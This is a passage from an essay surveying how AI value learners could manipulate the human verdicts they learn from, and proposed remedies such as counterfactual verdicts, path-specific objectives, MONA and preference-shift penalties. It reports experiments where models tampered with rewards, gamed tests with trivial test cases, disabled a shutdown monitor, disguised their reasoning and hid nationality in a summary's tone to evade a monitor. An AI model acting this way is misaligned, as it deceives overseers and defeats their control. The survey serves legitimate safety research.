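But influence can be open and still distort a verdict. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Suppose the assistant did disclose its scoring rule, and Sam, tired and glad to be told that nothing was wrong, kept talking to it. If manipulation required a hidden aim, Sam's new verdict would count as unmanipulated. In Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiments, knowing that a reply came from an AI did not protect people's verdicts, but they weren't told what the AI stood to gain, so fuller disclosure might work better.

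Covertness is also hard to measure. The simplest method is to ask people whether a system has influenced them, but people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. A value learner that used their answers to decide which verdicts to discount would again be relying on answers it could influence.

Harm is the least useful sign of manipulation when the verdict is about a mistake, because whether the assistant harmed Sam depends on whether the late email was bad for Sam, and the assistant was supposed to learn that from Sam's verdict. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject treating every change in a person as harmful, or all intentional influence as manipulation, although either rule could avoid this circularity. People change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better, and a program that chooses mathematics exercises is useless unless it changes what its students believe.

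### Asking for the reasons

In the newest proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) blame how value learners record what people want. They point out that a preference is only a ranking, with no record of why the person holds it. If Sam ranks email above sleep, the ranking is the same whether it comes from ambition, pressure at work or a compulsion. A learner that stores only rankings therefore can't distinguish a change Sam would endorse after reflection from one somebody else engineered.

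They make the same complaint about methods that remove errors from preferences. Such methods require a definition of full information, or a rule for which circumstances disqualify a choice, and rankings contain neither. The designer has to supply that definition or rule from outside, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's designer had to supply a normative assumption.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would store what people care about and how their values support one another. Such a model might record that Sam values sleep as a way to be patient with the children in the morning. After the therapy, Sam's new verdict on the email would connect to that older value. After the weeks with the assistant, the new verdict would rest on a claim about what everyone else does and would contradict the older value, which would still be in the model.

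This fits how people often judge each other's changes of mind. We ask a friend what changed their mind, and we trust the change more if the answer draws on things they already cared about. The approach also gives a value learner something to check besides which verdict came first. It is still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, and few working systems use it.

A system that gained from the new verdict could learn to supply reasons along with it. The assistant could tell Sam that answering email at night leaves the mornings free for the children. That may be true, and it draws on something Sam already cares about. To find out whether Sam changed their mind for that reason, or whether the assistant chose it because it would pass the check, somebody would need to know what the assistant would have said if it had nothing to gain from the answer.

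## Can the verdicts be put out of the system's reach?

A system gains nothing by changing a verdict if it learns only from verdicts that its actions can't affect. The simplest way to arrange this is to collect the verdicts first. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward function in an envelope, comparing three instructions a designer could give a new machine.

| The machine should maximise the reward function that... | Can the machine change it? |
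|---|---|
| somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago | No |
| somebody will write in this envelope in an hour's time | Yes, by writing it itself |
| somebody would have written in an hour's time if we had never switched the machine on | No. It can still write a message, but this tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there |

To follow the first instruction, Dana would judge the television evenings before the assistant arrived, and the assistant would use that verdict from then on. It would then gain nothing by soothing her, but it would keep relying on any error she made that day. If Dana had been ill without knowing it and blamed laziness, the assistant would go on treating rest as a lapse even after the doctor had explained the illness. The assistant could also infer little from an old verdict about choices Dana hadn't yet faced.

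The third instruction is more flexible because it lets the assistant follow changes in Dana's views, as long as those changes would have happened without the assistant's influence.

### Learning from a verdict that nobody gave

To turn the third instruction into a learning process, the designer chooses a default policy, π₀. For Dana's assistant, this might be to ask one plainly worded question at the end of each month and do nothing else. The designer then takes the ordinary learning process ρ, which may be riggable, and defines

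η₀(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × ρ(R | h),

where the sum runs over complete histories h. In words, take a possible world μ, imagine the system following the default policy in it, and see which reward function the ordinary process would have adopted at the end. This links each world to a reward function, as an uninfluenceable process requires. The system's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't alter what the default policy would have led to there.

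With the numbers from the earlier example in which the assistant treated Dana's verdict as evidence, soothing again lowers the assistant's expected score from 3.6 to 1.4. This example assumes only that there is a fact about what Dana would have said, which is easier to accept than the earlier assumption that Dana had a fixed want that the verdict could reveal.

### The child in the grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on the child choosing between banking and medicine, using a grid of four squares by three. The father stood one square west of the start and the mother two squares east, with the money just to the north and the stethoscope just to the south. As before, the money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1.

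The researchers used Q-learning to train two agents. The standard agent gave each career half weight until it asked a parent, and believed whichever parent it asked first. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so it treated whatever she would say as the right career. They used her answer as the true standard for both agents and ran each setup 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
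|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother, ask, and come back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the standard agent could predict the mother's answer but couldn't count the money in full until it heard her answer, so it took five steps instead of one. The middle row is the earlier case in which it avoided both parents. In the bottom row, it saved two steps by asking the father, but half the time his answer differed from the mother's and the agent pursued the wrong career. The counterfactual agent went straight to the right object in the first two cases. In the third, it took the longer walk to the mother because only her answer gave it relevant information.

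The default policy determined which answers counted as correct. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answers would have been correct by definition, and the standard agent in the bottom row would have made no mistake. The experiment also left out the harder parts of the problem. Each agent could choose which parent to ask but couldn't change a parent's mind, and the researchers built in how asking a parent changed each agent's beliefs about the right career.

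### Choosing and predicting the default

If the default is that nobody ever switched the assistant on, perhaps nobody asks Dana about the evenings and there is no verdict to learn from. The default therefore has to include a question. An uninfluenceable process requires a definition of "asking", which is easier to give here because the designers need to specify only one instance, such as a fixed sentence that appears on Dana's phone at nine on the last morning of the month. They would still have to define what counts as a reply from Dana rather than from a flatmate holding the phone, and decide whether Dana's judgement at nine in the morning is the right one to use.

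The assistant must then predict an answer that Dana never gives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a system can learn to do this if the causes of people's judgements are stable and work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. That assumption seems reasonable for a week of soothing. After two years, the assistant would have to describe a Dana who had never used it, and who might have a different job and different friends. Developers could compare its predictions with the verdicts of similar people who had no assistant, but this would only show whether the predictions were right on average. If the model is wrong, the assistant acts on a verdict that Dana didn't give and wouldn't have given.

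Everitt and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual system may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Suppose the assistant starts emailing Dana's sister for advice about the novel, and Dana tells it to stop. Under the default policy it would never have emailed her sister, so Dana would never have given the order, and the assistant may ignore it. The assistant is especially likely to ignore complaints about its own conduct for this reason, and those are among the corrections Dana most needs it to obey.

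If the designers let Dana change the learning process while it runs, they almost certainly make it riggable again.

### Finding the path to the score

Everitt and colleagues analyse such designs with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares represent the system's decisions, diamonds represent what it is trying to maximise, and circles represent everything else. In Dana's case, one chain of arrows runs from soothing to Dana's opinion, then to the verdict, then to the reward function the assistant adopts, and finally to its score.

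*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines when a system has an incentive to control something along such a chain. Let U be the system's score under its best policy, and let U(X_d) be its score if a variable X took the value it would have had after a different decision d, while the system's actual decision stayed the same. The system has a control incentive on X if, in some situation that can arise, the expected values of U and U(X_d) differ for some d. If X is Dana's opinion, U(X_d) is the score the assistant would get if it soothed Dana but Dana's opinion turned out as if it hadn't. For the original assistant this differs from U, so it has a control incentive on Dana's opinion.

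"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" proves that a causal diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable X, such as the human verdicts, if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. A chain shows only that the incentive is possible, but if there is no chain and the diagram is right, there is no incentive, however capable the system is.

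Everitt and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that determines its reward. In their example, a robot should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake, but the robot can also step on squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising robot would set both rewards to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. The researchers worked out the best policy under four other designs.

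| How the robot evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By its present reward function, allowing for the fact that a changed one would redirect its later actions | Avoids the user and delivers rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if that function would direct all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor switches the rewards itself, and delivers diamonds |
| By the reward function the user intends, with corrections as evidence of it | Visits the user as soon as possible, then delivers diamonds |
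| By the reward function the user would have set under a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and delivers diamonds |

The top row shows a risk in using old verdicts. If Dana's assistant plans by the March verdict and predicts that a new verdict would redirect it, it gains by preventing Dana from giving one. Planning as if the verdict will not change removes that gain.

If the system treats corrections as evidence about the intended reward function, its designers again have to specify how a person's statements depend on that function, because nobody can observe it directly. If they assume that people are noisily rational, the system will misread statements it has tampered with. A counterfactual verdict avoids this step, because researchers can at least in principle observe what Dana would say to a given question.

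Both designs still reward the system for getting information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might interrogate someone forcefully to get it. If an assistant asked Dana about television every night, Dana might reasonably want it to stop, even though it would not be rigging its learning process.

Their guarantees also assume that the user's feedback is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through what the system does with it. Verdicts about mistakes often break this assumption. After saying aloud that the evenings were a mistake, Dana may cancel a television subscription or promise a friend a chapter by Friday. An assistant scored on the novel's progress could then gain by getting Dana to say so, even if it learned nothing from the answer.

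### Giving no credit for a changed mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it deliberately. A person's opinion of their own choices fits this description well. Their method scores an action a as

U(a, Z₀),

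where Z₀ is how the delicate part Z would have developed under a default action. The score includes everything the action achieves by other routes, but nothing it achieves by changing Z.

If Z is Dana's opinion of the evenings, the assistant evaluates soothing as if it would not change Dana's answer. Soothing is then worth 3.6 − 1 = 2.6, compared with 3.6 for leaving Dana alone. The method also deals with a system that manipulates its teacher into smiling because its reward function counts smiles. If the designer classes the teacher's mood as delicate, neither the drug nor a good joke earns any reward, so a system whose only aim was to make the teacher smile would have no incentive to do anything.

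Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method with an agent on its way to an ice-cream cone. A short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing in the way. A long path is always open, but the ice cream melts, so it is worth only 1 point. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10 points, but an agent that evaluates its plans as if the person would stay put takes the long path.

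They also gave this agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally pushed the person by accident. After a push it took the short path, because the default starts from wherever the person is now. This raised its average score to 1.43. They see this as sensible adaptation to a changed situation, but it is less reassuring when the delicate thing is a verdict. Suppose the assistant soothes Dana in April just by being friendly. If the default for May starts from Dana's opinion at the end of April, the assistant treats the soothed verdict as Dana's own when it plans. It does this even though it never had a reason to produce that verdict, and small shifts can add up from month to month.

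Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to set the default. The designer can hold the opinion fixed, use a rule for how such opinions usually change, or simulate how the opinion would have changed under a trustworthy policy. Holding Dana's opinion as it was before the assistant arrived prevents the monthly drift but keeps Dana's early errors. A rule requires evidence about how people's verdicts change when no assistant is involved. Simulation is the most principled choice, but it requires the most accurate model of Dana.

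### When something else stands in for the opinion

Farquhar and colleagues note that no experiment can measure the quantity this method maximises, except for effects within a single step. To calculate it, the assistant has to know what would happen if Dana had a soothing conversation but held the opinion she would have held without it, a combination the assistant may never see. Designers can calculate the answer in a simulation they built themselves, but elsewhere they need further assumptions.

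*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how this can defeat the method. In its example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when the players buy weapons. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good. A player who loses to someone with the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. The designer therefore tells the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

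But the defeat also teaches the player how to use a mace. In everything the system has observed, learning to use the mace, overrating it and buying it occurred together. The data therefore fit both a model that attributes the purchase to the ranking and one that attributes it to the skill. If the system has learned the second model, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces.

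If the expensive weapon is a flashy sword instead, the method works. Both opponents teach the player that swords are useful, so skill can't substitute for the ranking.

Once soothed, Dana probably thinks less harshly of the evenings, sleeps better and stops mentioning the writing course. An assistant told to ignore the change of opinion could predict the same lenient verdict from the better sleep. The designer could hold sleep fixed too, then mood, then topics of conversation. But each addition makes the assistant ignore more of the ordinary effects of helping someone, and the designer has to think of every other effect that the system might use to predict the verdict.

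More varied data would help, because some people sleep better without changing their minds. Armstrong and Gorman warn that such cases may be rare and odd. In their game, the only player who sees the mace without overrating it might be an artist who buys it for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of everyone on that artist.

The method can still prevent some manipulation. A commenter under the post imagined a website that shows five links one at a time, each appearing only after the visitor clicks the one before. Visitors click a link about cats half the time. They click a first link about pandas only 40% of the time, but those who do become fascinated by pandas and click all the rest. Five panda links get 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat links get about 0.97. A system that ignores the change of interest predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the pandas, so it shows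 cats. The method prevents a manipulation that would have produced more clicks because the change of interest has no stand-in.

### Influence without an incentive

In a reply under the post, the researchers who defined control incentives agreed that a system may influence something as a side effect without having an incentive to control it. They had since renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer.

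Farquhar and colleagues found such side effects in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Not rewarding the recommender for changes in taste slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their tastes whether or not it is rewarded for the change.

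The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions. People's verdicts on their own mistakes look less stable to me. In the lottery experiments, people admitted mistakes at quite different rates under two questionnaires, even though neither research team stood to gain from a particular answer.

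Removing a system's credit for influence also removes its credit for useful influence. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Sahbane, Ward and Åslund tested path-specific objectives, which remove this credit, in two small games. In one, a player who is occasionally weak can bluff to avoid an attack. With no credit for affecting the opponent's decision, the player stopped bluffing and played the best honest policy. In the other, a player knows a number and scores mainly by helping a partner guess it. The same restriction left this player with nothing to learn, because it could score only by influencing the partner.

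Suppose Dana's assistant notices a doctor's letter showing that Dana was ill throughout March. Telling Dana about the letter would probably correct the verdict. But under a path-specific objective the assistant gets no credit for the correction, so it has no more reason to mention the letter than to hide it.

Sahbane and colleagues did better with a different method, which checked each new policy against a definition of deception and rejected it if it failed. This gave the best honest policy in both games. But the check needed a safe starting policy and went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. It also needed a definition precise enough for a program to apply, and nobody has one for a case like soothing.

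### Accepting corrections without seeking them

A more recent design, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), tries to make systems correctable without giving them a reason to influence the corrections. Hudson starts from the fact that simple rules tend to backfire. If designers forbid a system to refuse corrections, it gains by preventing people from sending them, while rewarding it for accepting corrections gives it a reason to provoke unnecessary ones.

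Hudson's solution is to give the system a free option to refuse any correction, and then to score its actions as though it always used that option. An action a earns

Q(a, refuse) + δ if the system accepts corrections, and Q(a, refuse) if it doesn't.

Q(a, refuse) is the expected total, measured by the system's present goal, if the system takes action a and refuses corrections, and δ is a small fixed bonus. Blocking a correction takes effort and adds nothing to Q, because Q is already calculated as if no correction takes effect. Provoking a correction adds nothing either, because the bonus is the same whether or not one arrives. The system picks the action that scores highest now, without planning for later bonuses, so its best choice is to pursue its present goal and accept corrections.

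In Dana's case, this would let the assistant accept orders that it would miss if it relied on a counterfactual verdict. The assistant would plan as if Dana's next verdict would change nothing, so it would lose 1 point by soothing her and gain none. It would still adopt the verdict when it came. It would also accept the order to stop emailing Dana's sister, which Dana would never have given under a quiet default.

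Hudson tested the idea on language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting faults in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When instructed to pass the tests and able to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of the tasks, as expected, because the design changes how a system responds to correction and leaves its original goal alone. Hudson gave the models the goal in a prompt without training them on it, and the corrections in the experiment were shutdowns, not people's judgements of their own choices.

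The drawback is that an assistant that plans as if Dana's answer would change nothing also gains nothing by asking. The machine that had to choose between cake and death had the same problem, and scoring each future by the reward function the machine would hold in that future was meant to solve it. Designers could instead have a separate program ask Dana on a fixed schedule, or build some reason to keep Dana informed into the original goal. Hudson leaves the matter to the original goal.

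The design also does not check where a correction came from. If a friendly tone or a late-night question accidentally softens Dana's verdict, the assistant will accept it as readily as an honest one.

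## Can influence on verdicts be limited instead of prevented?

Every design that prevents a system from influencing verdicts has a drawback. Counterfactual verdicts can miss complaints about the system's own conduct, and a system that plans as if answers changed nothing has no reason to ask questions. A designer could instead let the system influence people, but limit how much it can influence them or how much it gains by doing so. The system gains from influence when Δ × G > c, so it helps to shrink the change in the verdict (Δ) or the gap in scores (G), or to raise the cost (c).

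Researchers have tried such designs on games, code, loan decisions and shopping advice. None of the experiments asked people whether a choice from their own lives had been a mistake, although the shopping study came close by letting people return their purchases.

### How far ahead the system plans

The simplest adjustment is to the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose scores count when the system picks an action. Researchers used to disagree about which way to adjust it. Some advised keeping systems short-sighted, while others gave examples in which a system that looks only one step ahead still gains by influencing people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two camps by separating three effects of a shorter horizon:

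- It rules out influence that takes more steps than the system plans for.
- It leaves less time for influence to repay its cost.
- It hides any damage that influence does to later scores.

The first two effects favour short horizons. In the earlier example, soothing Dana lost the assistant 20 points but gained it more than that over five months. An assistant that planned only four months ahead would expect to gain only 19.2 points, so it would leave Dana alone.

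The theorem about people who can change once and never change back is the extreme case of this. It holds however much the system loses by influencing them, because the loss occurs only once and its effect on a long-run average shrinks towards zero.

The third effect is a reason to use long horizons. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but the user grows disillusioned and later recommendations score lower. A recommender that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

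Reassurance could work like clickbait. Suppose a soothing remark gains the assistant 3 extra points today, but Dana then trusts the assistant less, so it loses 1 point on each of the next four days. An assistant that plans one day ahead makes the remark. One that plans five days ahead expects a net loss of 1 point, so it doesn't make the remark. The longer horizon helps only because Dana notices and the score falls as a result. If she never sees through the reassurance, the assistant has no later loss to take into account.

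A short horizon therefore weakens one condition for the incentive, which is that the system's score after the verdict gives it credit for earlier actions. It does so only for influence that is rewarded late, so it would block a long campaign but not a single conversation. The persuasion experiments suggest that the campaign may be less dangerous, since eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion far less than one open conversation did.

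### Asking about a different action

Another way to reduce the credit is to train the system on people's approval of its actions instead of on the actions' consequences. The system can still tamper with the approval, for instance by soothing Dana just before asking how it is doing. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar worry about a personal assistant that learns to make its user give higher ratings.

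At each step, their method draws two actions independently from the system's current policy. The system carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training then uses the overseer's answer to make that second action more or less likely.

Suppose Dana would honestly give a plain question 5 marks and a soothing remark 4, but once soothed she adds 3 marks to whatever she rates next. If the assistant always asks her to rate what it has just done, she gives the soothing remark 7 and the plain question 5, so training favours soothing. If it instead soothes her half the time and asks her to rate an action drawn independently of what it has just done, the extra 3 marks fall on both actions equally often. The plain question then averages 6.5 and the soothing remark 5.5, which preserves the honest difference of one mark.

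Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could raise its apparent score by pushing the blocks.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty when a trained detector spotted tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
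| Approval of the action it had just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead. The agent in the third row no longer sought out the blocks to tamper with them, but it still tampered when it came across them. Decoupling the question from the action removed most of the remaining tampering. The second row shows how detecting and penalising manipulated verdicts may fail, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time without setting off the detector.

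The method's guarantee assumes that tampering raises the marks for every action equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action can raise its own marks more than the marks for other actions. Soothing Dana seems likely to do that, since it makes her more lenient about television and being soothed, but not about everything.

If the 3 extra marks go only to soothing, soothing averages 4 + 3p, where p is how often the assistant soothes, while the plain question stays at 5. Soothing scores higher whenever p is above one third. Below that, training still makes it less frequent. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method could still work despite such actions if they are rare enough, but an assistant that already soothes people often would soothe them even more. The experiment also used a simulated overseer that knew the game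 well, whereas Dana may not know which of two remarks would help more.

### Approving a step before its results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the same idea to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action a that maximises

reward now + expected total of later rewards.

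MONA replaces the second part with a forecast by the overseer, so the system maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval of a.

The overseer judges how useful the action will be, without waiting to see what it leads to. The system can still learn long plans, provided each step looks sensible to the overseer when the system takes it.

In the experiment closest to the problem of verdicts, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them, so it could influence the standard for judging its later work. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the task. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA instead led to a lower measured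 reward but better results on the thorough tests.

In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

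The third test was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box to score twice, and the MONA agent didn't.

In the two language-model experiments, both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. MONA therefore prevented these tricks without anyone having to spot them.

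For Dana's assistant, this would remove the credit that makes a week of soothing worthwhile. Soothing loses the assistant 1 point, and the easier verdict at the end of the month would no longer make up for that loss. The assistant would soothe Dana only if the overseer's approval for soothing her was more than 1 point higher than for leaving her alone.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval of its present step, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. They say that MONA cannot prevent a chatbot from flattering users within a single reply, and they advise making the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They also expected MONA to reduce performance somewhat, since a system can't learn a brilliant plan if its overseer doesn't see its value,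 and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### When the overseer's standards have already shifted

Approval in advance is only as reliable as the overseer's standards. Suppose that in March Dana would have given 4 marks to a nudge towards writing and 2 to a reassuring word about television. By May, Dana has come to believe that nothing people do willingly after work can be a mistake, and would reverse the marks. If Dana is the overseer, MONA will then train the assistant to reassure, because Dana will give each reassuring step the higher mark.

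MONA removes the assistant's incentive to bring about this shift to improve May's marks, but the shift can happen without that incentive. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated flattering replies more highly, and those replies also made them surer that they had been in the right. Even a system that is rewarded for each reply's rating and doesn't plan beyond that reply could therefore shift people's standards as a by-product, and people would then rate the next flattering reply even higher.

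Decoupling doesn't solve this either, because Dana's ranking has changed. The extra marks would cancel out if she had become more generous about everything.

Basing approval on results to correct for a biased overseer can restore the incentive to manipulate. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model finish the job and checking how the loan decision turned out. The summariser learned the trick again, using a tone that led the fixed copy to use nationality. Similarly, if an overseer approved the assistant's remarks according to how content Dana later turned out to be, the assistant would again have a reason to soothe her.

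### Putting a price on influence

A designer can penalize the system for moving people away from some baseline, instead of changing how it gets credit. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a recommender whose score has three parts. The first is how much users enjoy what they pick, judged by their tastes at the time. The other two score the same picks by the tastes users had at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender.

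The experiment used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. The simulation made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could score higher by moving users towards those tastes.

| Judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
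| Their tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their tastes under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

When the recommender planned further ahead, engagement rose and users ended up with picks that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but raised the sum of the three rows from about 6.3 to about 16. The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past clicks, the only kind of model a real company could have.

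A penalty can still be too small to prevent manipulation. Suppose for simplicity that Dana always calls the evenings a mistake if left alone and never does if soothed. Left alone, Dana gets help with the novel, which scores 2 by each of the three standards, for a total of 6. A soothed Dana gets a month of good series, which scores 10 by the new standard and 0 by the other two. Subtracting 1 point for soothing leaves 9, so the assistant still soothes Dana. To prevent this, the two baseline terms would each need more than 1.75 times the weight of the new standard's term, and a better series would require even more.

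The penalty therefore reduces the difference in value between verdicts but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. It also applies to harmless changes, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because no list of safe shifts will be complete.

### Capping the change

A cap forbids influence above a certain size however much the system would gain. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose one as part of a framework for governing how AI systems shape what people want. They compare a person's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and call the distance between them Δ(t). A policy is acceptable only if

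Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

The limit δ applies at each moment and the budget B applies to the whole period. If nobody can observe the preferences, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the probabilities of what the person would do, so the probability of a verdict can be used instead of the preferences. They report no experiments and leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits for designers to choose.

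Suppose the baseline is to leave Dana alone, which gives a 0.8 chance that Dana calls the evenings a mistake. Suppose too that the designer sets δ at 0.1, and that the assistant has seen the doctor's letter showing that Dana was ill throughout March.

| What the assistant does | Chance that Dana says "mistake" | Distance from baseline | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Makes one reassuring remark | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes |
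| Soothes Dana for a week | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |
| Shows Dana the letter | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |

The cap blocks the week of soothing, which would have gained the assistant 3.8 points, but leaves a smaller incentive in place. With a gap of 8 points, moving the verdict by the permitted 0.1 is worth 0.8 points. If making a single remark loses the assistant less than that, it has a reason to move the verdict by the full 0.1.

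The cap also blocks the letter, even though the letter is true, relevant and what Dana would want to know. The cap measures only how far a verdict moves, not why. Corrections often move people a long way, since a single fact can overturn a judgement, so a cap tight enough to stop manipulation will tend to stop the most useful corrections first.

A lasting shift counts against the budget again at every step, so a change of 0.1 that persists for five months uses up a budget of 0.5. After that, the assistant would have to return Dana to the baseline, even if the change came from learning something true.

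The formula compares expected preferences, so it can also miss large changes that average out. An assistant that gave Dana the full week of soothing with probability one in six would shift the expected verdict by only 0.1. The newsletter that made Dana want whatever was on offer would use none of the allowance, because it didn't change the overall frequency of "mistake".

Kanwal and Tran treat factual errors separately. Another of their constraints forbids a system from making people's relevant beliefs less accurate, and they add that it may help correct those beliefs where the evidence is reliable. But a policy has to satisfy every constraint, so the cap still applies to these corrections. A designer could instead change the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for a tutoring system, and an honest friend could similarly be the baseline for Dana's assistant.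 A friend would show Dana the letter, so hiding it would then be the violation.

That solves the problem of the letter by deciding beforehand what good influence is. A kind friend might also have told Dana that everyone needs rest, and then the cap would permit the soothing too. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction, and that designers then have to say which changes count as improvements.

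### Waiting until people know how things turned out

The designs so far restrict the system, but another option is to ask people for their ratings later, when they know more. People who rate advice straight after receiving it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings that evaluators gave only after seeing the outcome.

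Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so the outcomes were simulated. A simulated customer talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. A language model then worked out whether the purchase met the customer's needs, and a simulated evaluator compared two such episodes, knowing their results. The chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating, because the simulated result didn't depend on what it had claimed about the product.

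The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about product features only from the chatbot. They rated the service, found out whether any purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and could return what they had bought.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings with hindsight |
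|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings were barely different for a chatbot that helped them and one that left them worse off than buying nothing. Returning a purchase is close to a verdict that buying it was a mistake, and hindsight training cut returns by almost two thirds. But the researchers had assigned the requirement, so there was a fact about whether each purchase was a mistake, whereas no product specification could settle whether Dana's evenings were well spent.

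Hindsight limits the system's influence on what people say, because a buyer can see that a promise of 8K resolution was false once the television arrives. A delay could also limit the influence of persuasion that wears off. For example, soothing might lower the chance of a "mistake" verdict by 0.6 at first, with the effect halving every month.

| When Dana gives the verdict | Gain if the effect halves monthly | Gain if the effect lasts |
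|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.6 × 8 − 1 = 3.8 | 3.8 |
| After one month | 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 1.4 | 3.8 |
| After two months | 0.15 × 8 − 1 = 0.2 | 3.8 |
| After three months | 0.075 × 8 − 1 = −0.4 | 3.8 |

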